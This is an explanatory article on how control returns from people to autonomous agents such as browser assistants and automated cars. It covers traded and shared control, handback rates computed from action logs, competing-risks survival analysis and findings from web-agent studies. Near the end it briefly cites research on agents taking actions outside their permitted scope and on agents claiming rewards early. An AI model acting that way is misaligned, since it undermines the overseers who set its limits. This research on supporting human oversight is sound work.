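# Handing Control Back to Autonomous Agents: How It Is Defined, Measured and Designed

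## What does it mean to hand control back to an agent?

A handback is the return of control from a person to an agent after the person has stepped in and done part of the work. An agent is a software or robotic system, such as a web or coding assistant or a partly automated car, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal a person has set. Engineers and psychologists have studied changes of control between people and machines since the 1970s, first in settings such as aircraft cockpits, later in cars, and recently in software that operates a web browser for a user.

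A small browser example shows all the parts of handing control back. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing web tasks with an agent. In one error they describe, the agent chose a location filter from a drop-down menu before completing the product search. Suppose the user pauses the agent, clears the filter with one click, runs the search with another, and presses "resume", and the agent then carries on from the results page.

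The agent in those recordings ran in a browser extension that Ou, Huq and colleagues built for this kind of joint work (*COWPILOT*, 2025). The extension shows each step the agent proposes for at most five seconds, highlighting the relevant button or field and giving a short explanation. If the user does nothing, the agent executes the step. If the user rejects or pauses it, the extension records what the user does on the page, and a language model translates those clicks and keystrokes into the same set of actions the agent uses. When the user presses "resume", the recording stops and the agent chooses its next step with the user's steps in its history. The user can take control and hand it back any number of times in one task.

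The takeover is the moment the person begins to act in the agent's place. In the filter case, that is the first click, shortly after the person presses "pause". The manual interval is the period in which the person acts, which here consists of two clicks. The handback comes when the person presses "resume", and everything the agent does from then on is resumed work. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agentic systems and treated interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, separately from takeover, where the user works directly in the task environment or on steps of the agent's workflow. Someone who pauses the agent, reads the page and lets it continue has interrupted it but not taken over, so there is nothing to hand back.

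In retained control, the person keeps control after a takeover until the task ends. For example, a user clears the filter and runs the search, then goes on to pick the product and finish the purchase. Guo and colleagues found a group of users who tended to do this. They stepped in rarely and late, and mostly completed the task themselves. Guo and colleagues call this group "Takeover", although users in the other groups took over as well. The group differed in what its members did after taking over, which the study measured with a handback rate, the share of manual intervals after which the agent takes at least one further action.

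### What the agent gets back

"Control" can mean at least three things: who takes the next action, who may stop or overrule the other, and who is responsible for the result. Handing control back to an agent usually transfers only the first.

After "resume", the agent does the clicking, but the user keeps the right to overrule it by rejecting its next proposal or pausing it again. That right is weaker than it looks. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation that originated with Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. Inagaki considers the human the final authority only up to level 5. The browser extension's five-second window fits level 6, so a user who hands back control and then looks away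 for six seconds has in effect agreed to a click.

In some systems, the machine has the authority to overrule the human. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. Control returns to the automation here without anyone handing it over in the ordinary sense. Such systems are exceptions, and designers reserve them for situations when there is no time to ask the human.

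Handing control back to an agent does not settle who is responsible for the result. One participant in the browser study told the agent to buy a sweater from the first shop on a list. If the agent had bought the wrong one after a handback, the participant would still have had to return it. In a car crash, responsibility depends on law and contract, and the fact that the automation was steering is one of several relevant facts.

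The literature often blurs these meanings. When Inagaki writes that a human or a computer is "responsible for a function", the phrase means only that one of them is carrying it out. *The Human-Agent Handoff*, UX Design Institute's guide for interface designers, describes a change of control as a "transfer of responsibility", which doesn't distinguish doing a task from answering for it. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) are more careful in *Intervention User Interfaces*, asking designers to communicate the distribution of responsibilities as well as the actual control.

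Driving research shows why the distinction matters. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) describes a car and its driver by what each is doing at a given moment, not by what each ought to be doing. If two drivers give steering and speed back to identical systems, and one watches the road while the other sleeps, the paper puts them in different driving states because it treats monitoring as a separate task. Both drivers have handed back the same actions, but if the system needs a human to monitor the road, only the first is still doing so.

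### Trading and sharing

A handback in the strict sense occurs only in traded control, where either the person or the agent is in control at any moment. Cruise control that the driver switches on and off is an example. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor both exert force on the steering wheel. The distinction comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) still builds on it.

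A simple formula for shared driving makes the difference visible. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give it as

u_s = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

where u_h is the human's input, u_c is the automatic controller's, u_s is what the vehicle receives, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees to the left, the controller 4 degrees to the left, and λ is 0.5, the vehicle receives 7 degrees. At λ = 1 the human drives alone and at λ = 0 the machine does. Traded control uses only these two end values: a takeover sets λ to 1 and a handback sets it to 0. Under shared control the weight can slide, and there may be no single moment that anyone could mark as the handback. A handback time for such a system depends on which value of λ the researcher picks as the threshold.

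Sources use the terms "shared control" and "traded control" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues swap the two definitions, using "traded control" when both parties are active at once. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters, and that many of those arrangements are traded control. *A topology of shared control systems* reports little consensus on what "shared control" covers.

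Control can also change hands for only part of a task. In Inagaki's example, airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may give vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often give it both during the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A driver can likewise hand over speed and steering separately. A coding agent could in principle get the tests back while the person keeps control of the file they were editing. A person who hands back control may therefore be handing back only part of it, so it is worth asking which part.

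In the browser case, the person and the web agent trade control rather than share it. While the person is working manually, the extension keeps recording, and the agent receives information about the person's steps but takes none of its own.

### How a return begins

Lu and colleagues classify changes of control in cars by whether the change is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. Three of the six resulting types leave the automation in control. In these, the driver chooses to initiate the change, the driver is required to initiate it, or the automation initiates it.

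When an agent starts the return of control, it can offer to continue and wait for the person to accept, or it can resume without anyone's approval at that moment, such as when a set period ends or a roadworks site has been passed. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) calls whoever requests the change the initiator and whoever gets the request the receiver. An agent that offers to resume is the initiator, but the person still has to accept.

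Even a return of control that the person starts can be hard to recognise. Schmidt and Herrmann imagine someone in an autonomous car who has been pressing the accelerator and now lifts their foot. This could mean that the person wants to slow down or wants the automatic speed control back. A "resume" button avoids this ambiguity because, unlike a pedal or steering wheel, it has no other use.

### Words that usually mean the opposite direction

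Most research on changes of control is about machines handing control to people. The imbalance is large in driving research. De Winter and colleagues cite one survey of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated system, and another of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. The vocabulary for describing changes of control developed around this work.

"Handoff" is the term most likely to mislead people reading about software agents. The UX Design Institute defines a human-agent handoff as the moment when an AI system transfers control or decision-making "back to a human user". Its guide gives the example of an AI travel agent that has found two flights, one cheaper and one at better times, and needs the user to choose. The handback would come after the user chooses, but the guide has no separate name for it.

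The term "handover" is also ambiguous. Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and traced the inconsistent usage to 73 of them. Some authors use "handover" for the driver's resumption of control, and others for a release of control by either side. One 2017 taxonomy uses "handback" for the driver giving control to the car. Maggi and colleagues propose that every change of control involves two parallel processes, a takeover by the side that receives control and a handover by the side that releases it. This separates the two roles clearly, but under it a person who presses "resume" performs a handover while the agent performs a takeover, so "takeover" no longer implies that a human stepped in. The safest way to interpret any finding is to check who was acting before and after the change.

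### Intervention as a temporary change

Schmidt and Herrmann, writing about automated systems in general, including cars, smart homes and factories, make the return of control part of their definition of intervention. They define an intervention as a user's action during the use of an automated system that starts a diversion from its preset behaviour. It is unplanned, exceptional and quick to begin. It is also temporary, so the automated routine must eventually resume, either after a certain time or through an explicit act by the user. A lasting change is configuration. For example, a driver who steers a different way to work one morning is intervening, but a driver whose workplace has moved needs to change the car's settings.

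Schmidt and Herrmann's warning example is a truck with automatic distance-based braking. Drivers switch the function off and forget to switch it on again. According to Schmidt and Herrmann, this regularly causes accidents on highways, but they give no figures. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) adds that one reason drivers switch it off is that a car joining the highway cuts in close ahead and triggers unwanted braking. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so. With the on/off switch, a driver can keep control without ever deciding to, and may go on believing that the automatic braking is active. Human-factors researchers use the term "mode confusion" for such a false belief about who or what is in control.

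Intervention is broader than takeover. Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they require. For a continuous process such as parking, the lowest level is to halt the machine and wait, for instance until a group of children has passed. At the next level, the user does the work in detail for a while, such as driving through a construction site. At the level above that, the user temporarily changes a rule or threshold, which the machine then follows, as when a passenger has the car slow down through fine scenery. Only the second level involves a takeover, and therefore a handback. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users.

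In another way, Schmidt and Herrmann's notion of intervention is narrower, because it requires the automated process to resume. A user who clears the wrong filter and then completes the purchase alone has taken over but has not intervened in their sense. Guo and colleagues count a takeover as an intervention whether or not the user hands control back, and treat the return as something to measure.

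How easily control returns to the agent matters for oversight because people consider the whole interruption before they step in. Herrmann contrasts an intervention with an emergency stop, after which someone has to restart the system. Restarting can be slow and awkward, so people tend to avoid the button and let a doubtful process run. Herrmann argues this without measurements and concedes that complete intervention interfaces do not yet exist to test, but it is plausible that people need an easy way to hand control back before stepping in becomes easy. An easy return also carries a risk, since a person who trusts the agent more than its reliability warrants may give control back to an agent that is not fit to have it. The user who clears the filter, for example, has repaired the page but cannot tell by pressing "resume" whether the agent will pick the same filter again on the next search.

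## How is a handback measured in an action log?

An action log lists a task's steps in order and records whether the person or the agent took each one. Guo and colleagues computed four numbers per user from such logs, one of them the handback rate, and used them to form their groups of users. Ou and colleagues had earlier proposed agent-driven completion, the share of tasks whose last step the agent took. All five measures can be worked out from a string of letters. Take a task of ten steps, with A for a step by the agent and H for a step by the human:

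A A H H A A A H A H

The person takes over for steps 3 and 4, again for step 8, and again for step 10. The log therefore has three manual intervals, four human steps and six agent steps.

### The five formulas

For one user, count over all of that user's tasks. Let N be the number of tasks, S the number of steps, S_h the human steps, S_a the agent steps, and M the manual intervals. Then

frequency = M / S

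intensity = S_h / S_a

position = (1 / S_h) · Σ (t / L)

handback rate = (1 / M) · Σ b

agent-driven completion = (tasks whose last step the agent took) / N

The formula for position sums over all human steps, where t is the step's number within its task and L is the length of that task. The formula for the handback rate sums over all manual intervals, where b is 1 if the interval ends before the task's last step and 0 otherwise.

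| Measure | Calculation on the ten-step log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | 3 intervals / 10 steps | 0.30 |
| Intervention intensity | 4 human steps / 6 agent steps | 0.67 |
| Normalised position | (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 | 0.625 |
| Handback rate | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Agent-driven completion | 0 of 1 task | 0 |

The formulas pool counts across a user's tasks before dividing, so a task with many takeovers weighs more than a task with one. Suppose a user takes over four times in one task and hands back each time, then takes over once in another task and keeps control. The pooled handback rate is 4/5, while the average of the two tasks' rates, 1 and 0, is 1/2.

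Ou and colleagues interpret a high value of agent-driven completion as evidence that the agent can recover after a human intervenes. But the measure also includes tasks in which nobody intervened, because those end with an agent step too. With their stronger model, users intervened an average of 0.73 times per task, so at least 27% of tasks had no intervention to recover from. Their results table also seems to count only successful tasks. When the agent worked alone, it took every last step, so the value would be 1 if failed tasks counted, but the table shows 0.48, the same as the success rate. Anyone comparing this measure across studies needs to know whether the numerator includes failed tasks.

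### Frequency, intensity and position

Intervention frequency is the number of takeovers divided by all steps, including the human's own. If the first manual interval in the example had lasted twelve steps instead of two, the log would have twenty steps and the frequency would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, although the person still took over three times. Dividing by agent steps alone gives 3/6 in both versions. This is also closer to what most readers will take "frequency" to mean, which is how often the agent's work prompted someone to step in.

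Guo and colleagues define intensity in two ways. Their formula is the ratio of human steps to agent steps, but a table in the same paper describes intensity as the percentage of human actions. On the ten-step log, the ratio is 67% and the percentage is 40%. The ratio has no upper limit and is undefined if the agent never acts. A ratio r is equivalent to a share of r / (1 + r) of all steps. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses the share and calls it the human intervention rate.

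It is unclear from the printed figures which definition of intensity the table uses. Standard tasks averaged 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps, so the ratio of human to agent steps is 22.5% and the human share of all steps is 18.4%, but the printed intensity is 21.63%. For tasks that participants chose themselves, the ratio is 14.8% and the share is 12.9%, but the printed value is 16.06%. Averaging task by task instead of pooling might explain these gaps. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, while the averages imply about 500 over the 400 tasks, and this larger gap is harder to explain. Recomputing intensity from the raw logs is safer than using any of these percentages in a comparison.

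Normalised position is an average over human steps rather than takeovers, so a long manual interval pulls it towards the end of the task. If two people take over at step 5 of a twenty-step task, and one hands back after a single step while the other keeps control to the end, their positions are 0.25 and 0.625. The second person appears to intervene later, although both took over at the same step. This effect may explain some of the lateness in the group that Guo and colleagues describe as intervening late and rarely handing back. Using only the first step of each manual interval would remove the effect; on the ten-step log it gives (0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.70.

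### Where the handback rate misleads

Suppose step 10 in the example was the click on "place order". The agent had nothing left to do, so the person had nothing to hand back. The formula still gives b = 0, so the case is classified as retained control, just as it would be if the person had kept the agent out of the last twenty steps of a long task.

The opposite error is also possible. The agent built by Ou and colleagues ends a task with a "finish" action. A person might place the order and press "resume", leaving the agent only to declare the task complete. If the log records that declaration as a step, it shows a handback and an agent-driven completion, even though the agent did none of the remaining work.

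A user who never intervenes has no manual intervals, so the rate is 0/0. This is a practical problem because Guo and colleagues grouped users with k-means, which needs a number for every feature, and one of the resulting groups contains no interventions. Filling the gap with 0 treats these users like people who never give control back, and filling it with 1 treats them like people who always do, although neither behaviour was observed. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026), which scores an analyst and a chart-designing agent from their shared event log, handles this better by printing a dash wherever a condition has no interventions.

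The formula also doesn't account for how long the agent keeps control. In the example, the agent takes only step 9 before the person takes over again, but this handback counts as much as the one after step 4, which led to three agent steps. One could require at least two agent steps before the next takeover, unless the agent finishes the task in one. The handback rate then drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Leaving out the final click instead, because no work remained, gives 2/2, and making both changes gives 1/2. A reader who sees only a handback rate of 67% cannot know how much it depends on these choices.

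A log that records only executed steps misses some failed handbacks. If the person presses "resume", rejects the agent's first proposal and goes on working, the agent has executed nothing, so the log shows one unbroken run of human steps. Ou and colleagues count an intervention each time the user pauses the agent to act, so their count could be higher than the number of manual intervals in the same log.

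A less obvious problem lies in the arithmetic. Within a task, every manual interval except possibly the last is followed by an agent step, since otherwise the next takeover could not occur. Let R be the number of tasks that end with a human step. Then

handback rate = 1 − R / M

agent-driven completion = 1 − R / N

where the second line counts all tasks, failed ones included. Both measures rest on the same count and differ only in the denominator. Take two users who each do ten tasks and finish five of them personally. One takes over once in each of those five tasks and never in the others, so M is 5 and the handback rate is 0. The other takes over three times in every task, so M is 30 and the handback rate is 0.83. Agent-driven completion is 0.5 for both. The second user may be more willing to return control, or may simply have had an agent that kept going wrong. A high handback rate is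 therefore hard to interpret without the number of takeovers per task next to it.

### Steps and seconds

None of the five measures accounts for how long each step takes. Suppose that each agent step in the example took 10 seconds, the human steps 3 and 4 took 5 seconds each, step 8 took 90 seconds because the person was comparing two products, and step 10 took 20 seconds. The person took 40% of the steps but was in control for two thirds of the time (120 of 180 seconds). The manual interval at step 8 has half as many steps as the first one but lasts nine times as long.

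The number of human steps also depends on how the browser extension's language model translates the user's clicks and keystrokes. Typing and correcting a search term may appear as one step or three. This difference changes intensity, frequency and position, but usually not the handback rate.

Robotics researchers more often count time, because a robot's log consists of frames recorded at a fixed rate. *I3L* (2026), which describes a way of training mobile robots from human corrections, marks each frame with h = 1 if a human is intervening and h = 0 if not. The number of takeovers is then

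K = h_0 + Σ (1 − h_{t−1}) · h_t

that is, the number of frames in which a human is in control but was not in the frame before, plus one if the human starts in control. Dividing the number of human frames by the frame rate gives the time under human control. Swapping the roles of the two frames, Σ h_{t−1} · (1 − h_t), counts the handbacks. With the ten-step log written as 0011000101, the formulas give three takeovers and two handbacks.

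Takeovers per minute and time under human control can move in opposite directions. *AURA* (2026) replayed 29 recorded scenarios of remotely supervised robots in cities under different assumptions about how long a takeover lasts. When takeovers were assumed to last longer, time under human control rose but takeovers became less frequent, because a person who stays in control for three seconds deals with problems that would otherwise have caused a second or third takeover. A drop in takeover frequency may therefore mean that people have become slower to hand back control.

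### Handback as one of several endings

A person in a manual interval may hand control back, finish the task alone, or give up on it. The handback rate doesn't distinguish between the last two outcomes, and it ignores how long any of the three took. A method from medical statistics treats the outcomes separately.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, define a competing risk as an event that makes the event of interest impossible. A patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease, and a person who has finished the purchase can no longer hand the task back to the agent. Censoring, by contrast, means that observation ends before the event has been seen, as when a study closes while some patients are still alive. A manual interval is censored if the recording stops partway through it, because the person may have pressed "resume" a moment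 later.

To apply the method, start a clock at each takeover and let it run until the manual interval ends. The clock can count seconds or human steps. With steps, let T be the number of human steps in the interval and K the kind of ending. The hazard of ending k at step t, in the form given by *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023), is

λ_k(t) = Pr(T = t, K = k | T ≥ t)

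The handback hazard at step t is the probability that a person's interval of control ends in a handback at that step, given that it has lasted at least until then. A handback hazard of 0.2 at step 3 means that one in five people who reach a third step hand back control right after it.

The cumulative incidence is the probability that the interval has ended in way k by step t. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis*, write it as

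F_k(t) = Pr(T ≤ t, K = k)

The hazard covers only people who are still working by hand, while the cumulative incidence covers everyone who took over, including those whose interval has already ended without a handback.

To estimate them, count the intervals still running at each step, n(t), and those that end there in way k, d_k(t). The estimated hazard is d_k(t) / n(t). The cumulative incidence is a running sum in which each hazard is multiplied by the estimated share of intervals that lasted that long:

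F_k(t) = Σ S(s − 1) · λ_k(s), for s = 1 to t

Here S(s − 1) is the share that had not ended in any way before step s. Statisticians call this the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

### Ten manual intervals, worked through

Suppose a study records ten manual intervals. Five end in a handback, three end with the person completing the task, and one ends with the task abandoned. In the remaining interval, the recording stops after two human steps.

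| Human step | Still running | Handback | Completed by person | Abandoned | Recording stops | Handback hazard | Cumulative incidence of handback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

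At step 1, two of ten people hand back control and one finishes the task, so 70% of the intervals continue. At step 2, two of the remaining seven intervals end in a handback. The hazard is 2/7, which adds 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.20 to the cumulative incidence of handback. At step 6, the one remaining interval ends in a handback, so the hazard is 1, but the step adds only 0.125 because an estimated 12.5% of intervals last this long. The final figures are 52.5% for handback, 35% for completion by the person and 12.5% for abandonment, which sum to 100%.

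The ordinary handback rate for the same data is 5/10 (50%) if the interrupted interval counts as retained control, and 5/9 (about 56%) if the researcher drops it. The estimate of 52.5% lies between the two because the method treats the interrupted interval like the four that went on past step 2. One of those four ended in a handback, so the interrupted interval counts as a quarter of a handback, which gives 5.25/10, or 52.5%.

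The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the best-known method for data with censoring, overestimates the share of people who hand back control if completion and abandonment are treated as censoring, because it handles only one kind of event. Here, the estimated share who never hand back becomes 8/10 × 5/7 × 0 = 0, which implies that everybody eventually returns control. That estimate describes a hypothetical situation in which people can neither finish a task nor give up on it. The error is large because, with only ten intervals, one late handback is enough to push the result to 100%. Larger samples show a smaller error in the same direction. Among 16,237 patients with heart failure, Austin and colleagues estimated the five-year incidence of cardiovascular death at 43.0% with Kaplan–Meier and 36.8% with the cumulative incidence.

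When no recording stops early, the final cumulative incidence equals the observed share of cases in which the event occurred, as *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions* (2020) shows for deaths in hospital. In a browser study that follows every task to its end, it therefore equals the handback rate. The method is still useful in such a study because the rest of the curve shows how soon handbacks occur, and because it gives separate figures for completion and abandonment.

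Separate hazards also help a designer compare two interfaces. Suppose that at every human step the chance of a handback is 0.2 and the chance that the person finishes the task is 0.1. If nobody gives up, the share of intervals that end in a handback is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. If the designer then adds a shortcut that raises the chance of finishing to 0.2 per step, that share falls to one half, even though people who are still working are just as likely to hand back control at each step. Someone looking only at the handback rate might wrongly blame the "resume" button and start redesigning it.

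In the heart-failure data, for example, cancer had almost no association with the rate of cardiac death among patients who were still alive (hazard ratio 0.96). But it was associated with a clearly lower incidence of cardiac death overall (ratio 0.82), because many cancer patients died of something else first. Austin and colleagues recommend modelling the hazard of each event to study causes, and the cumulative incidence to predict how many people will experience an event. A study of why people return control therefore needs the hazard of a handback, while a company that wants to know how often its agent will get work back needs the cumulative incidence.

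### How far researchers have taken the method

No study of handbacks to an agent appears to have used competing risks. Driving researchers have used survival methods to study takeovers, in which control passes the opposite way, from the car to the driver. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) analysed how quickly drivers reacted in 304 takeovers. Karimi, Hassani Barbin and colleagues (2025) also used survival methods in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*.

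For software agents, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies time-to-event analysis to the step at which an agent first claims a reward it could have waited for, and treats agents that have not done so by step 20 as censored. It models only one kind of event, and no human is in control. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models competing events, but these end the agent's own run: approved completion, a safe stop, or an action outside its permitted scope. None of the 102 published safety evaluations Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the model, and 79 of them counted running out of the step budget as failure. A handback study also mistakes a step limit for an outcome if it counts a task that hits the limit during a manual interval as retained control.

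Treating such a task as censored is better, but the standard methods assume that people whose recording stops are as likely to hand back later as people who remain under observation. A step limit fixed in advance can violate this assumption. In a task capped at 30 steps, someone who takes over at step 28 has at most three steps on record, compared with up to 26 for someone who takes over at step 5. If people who take over late are also more inclined to finish the task themselves, the cap tends to cut short the intervals that would have ended in retained control. Comparing early and late takeovers would show whether this is happening.

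Selecting data before the analysis can bias the results more. In the browser study by Guo and colleagues, participants had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit. This kept the data balanced between users, but people were unlikely to submit attempts they had given up on. An abandonment rate computed from the submitted logs would probably be too low, and no statistical correction can recover the missing attempts.

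The intervals are also not independent, because several come from the same person, and often from the same task. A hundred intervals from five people provide much less information about people in general than one each from a hundred people, so the margins of error have to account for differences between users.

Researchers could test a handback measure on simulated users before trying it on people, as Li and Nakahara did for other measures of collaboration. They programmed a simulated analyst with a known tendency to accept the agent's proposals, ran 4,980 sessions, and checked whether the measure computed from the log followed that tendency. The match was clearest when the simulated analyst had no expertise and much weaker otherwise. A handback measure could be checked the same way, using a simulated user with fixed hazards for handing back, finishing and giving up. This would test only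 whether the measure is calculated correctly, because the programmer chooses how the simulated user behaves.

### What the log must record

The five simple measures need only the order of the steps and who took each one. If the person and the agent can work at the same time, a single string of A and H would impose a false order on overlapping steps, so the log needs a start and an end time for each party's activity. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of designers sharing a workspace with an agent, used timestamps to divide each session into periods when the agent was active and periods when it was not, then marked the events within each period.

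Measuring handback time also requires timestamps, and one per step is not enough. For example, a user might press "pause" at 0 seconds, make the first click at 12, make the last click at 20 and press "resume" at 31, with the agent executing its next step at 44. The time from takeover (the first click) to handback (pressing "resume") is 19 seconds. Counting from the pause gives 31 seconds, while counting from the first click to the agent's next step gives 32, including the agent's 13-second delay. That delay is realistic, since agent steps took about 13 seconds on average on the standard tasks recorded by Guo and colleagues. A study that uses only the times of executed steps will overestimate how long people take to return control, and a faster agent will seem to make them quicker.

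The log should also record whether the user, the agent or a timer triggered each switch. A handback rate of 90% is weak evidence of people's willingness to hand back control if a timer triggered most of the handbacks. If the agent offered to take control back, the log should include the time of the offer and the user's reply, including refusals, so that researchers can measure the time to handback from when the agent was ready rather than from the takeover.

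When a manual interval ends, the log must show whether the user handed control back, finished the task themselves or abandoned it, or whether the recording stopped. The last two are easy to confuse because a closed browser tab can mean either. Asking the user a short question would often show which one happened.

The amount of work remaining is the hardest field to fill in. Guo and colleagues logged the action, the actor, the time and a snapshot of the web page, and a rater could use such snapshots to judge what was left to do. Counting the remaining steps is fairly easy on a benchmark task with a known route, but on a task the user made up, somebody has to estimate them. The remaining work should be measured at the takeover, because none is left at the end of a manual interval in which the person finishes the task. Excluding intervals with no work left at the end would remove every completed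 case and push the handback rate towards 100%. Intervals that began with a single step left can fairly be excluded, since a handback was never possible in them. If the completion at step 1 in the table above was such an interval, excluding it raises the estimated share of handbacks from 52.5% to 58%.

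## What have studies of web and coding agents found?

Two research projects have recorded people taking control from a web agent and giving it back, both using the browser extension CowPilot. There is much more data on coding agents, but it mostly shows when people interrupt an agent or object to its work, not what they then do themselves. The direct evidence on handbacks to software agents therefore comes from a few hundred browser tasks, most of them done with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

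### A strong agent and a weak one

Huq and colleagues (2025), in *COWPILOT*, tested the extension in January 2025 on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. Three of the authors served as the users, working with one agent running on GPT-4o and another on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. People working without an agent completed 89% of the tasks and took 9.93 steps on average.

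| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success, person and agent together | 95% | 81% |
| Agent steps per task (together) | 6.36 | 4.77 |
| Human steps per task (together) | 1.14 | 4.15 |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Human steps per intervention | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Tasks completed with the agent taking the last step | 52% | 5% |
| Implied handback rate | 34–41% | 17–34% |

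The steps per intervention and the handback rates are calculated from the paper's averages. Dividing 1.14 human steps by 0.73 interventions gives 1.6 steps per intervention, and dividing 4.15 by 1.15 gives 3.6 for the weak agent. People intervened 1.6 times as often with the weak agent and took 2.3 times as many steps each time, so most of their extra work came from longer interventions.

People might keep control for longer when an agent is weak because it leaves more to repair, or because they stop giving work back to it. The second explanation seems more likely given the completion figures. With Llama, 81% of tasks succeeded, but the agent took the last step in only 5% of all tasks, and the person finished the other 76%. The average of 3.6 steps probably mixes short repairs with long stretches in which the person completed the task.

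The handback rates follow from the share of tasks that end with a human step. With GPT-4o, people successfully finished 43% of all tasks themselves (95% minus 52%), and they may also have taken the last step in the 5% that failed. At 0.73 interventions per task, the handback rate is therefore between about 34% (1 − 0.48/0.73) and 41% (1 − 0.43/0.73). This assumes that each counted intervention is one period of manual control. If users sometimes paused twice within one period, the true rates are lower. Even people who had built the tool and were using the better of the two agents kept control after more than half of their interventions. In some of those cases, the agent may have had nothing left to do.

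Huq and colleagues emphasise that the agent took 84.8% of the steps and drove half of the successes. But GPT-4o alone completed 48% of the tasks, and in joint work it took the last step in 52% of the tasks, all successful. Nearly all the improvement from 48% alone to 95% with a person appears in tasks that the person finished. A short intervention may have rescued some of the tasks the agent finished, while people may have finished others that the agent could have managed. The averages don't separate these cases, so they give little support to the idea that the agent usually recovers once someone has helped it.

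The comparison with people working alone is weak evidence. If each author did all 27 tasks, there were 81 runs per setting, and the difference between 95% and 89% is about five runs. The authors also knew the interface and did the same tasks in more than one setting, so practice may have helped them. The difference between the two agents is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

### Why people took over

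In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same extension with 20 participants aged 20 to 30. Each did ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The agent ran on GPT-4o throughout. One participant's task involved a meeting on Monday 17 March, which suggests that the recordings date from early 2025.

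Participants gave three kinds of reason for stepping in. Often the agent had made a mistake or was stuck repeating an action that did not work. Sometimes it did something reasonable that the user did not want. For instance, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and only realised they had a preference when they saw what the agent was choosing. People also stepped in when the web page was too difficult for the agent, as with captchas and complicated drop-down menus, or stopped it in advance because they feared an irreversible mistake.

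How much the agent can usefully do next depends on why the user took over. A user who solves a captcha has removed the only obstacle and can sensibly press "resume", but one who stepped in to prevent an irreversible mistake has little reason to return control until the risky step is done. The paper does not report how often each reason occurred or how often users then handed control back, although the logs and participants' comments together might show this.

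A person may also take over because the agent asks them to, then fail to return control because they misunderstood the request. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people who tried to make slides with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Operator repeatedly asked them to use its "Take Over" function to sign in to Google Slides. The paper reports that users thought they were being asked to make the slides, when they were supposed to sign in and return control. A handback rate would count such a user as keeping control, even though they had only misread the request.

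### Four groups from twenty people

Huq, Wang and colleagues used k-means to group their participants by the four measures from the action logs, and chose to have four groups. The method places one centre point per group among the data, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

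| Group | How often they step in | When | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They tend to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, with many steps | Fairly late | They return control some of the time |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently return control |

The labels describe real differences in the recordings, but there is only weak evidence for four types of people. K-means with four centres produces four groups from almost any set of 20 people, even if behaviour varies smoothly from person to person. The paper calls its groups "distinct and stable" but reports no test of either property. Possible tests include leaving out a few participants to see whether the others stay grouped together, or comparing the result with three and five groups.

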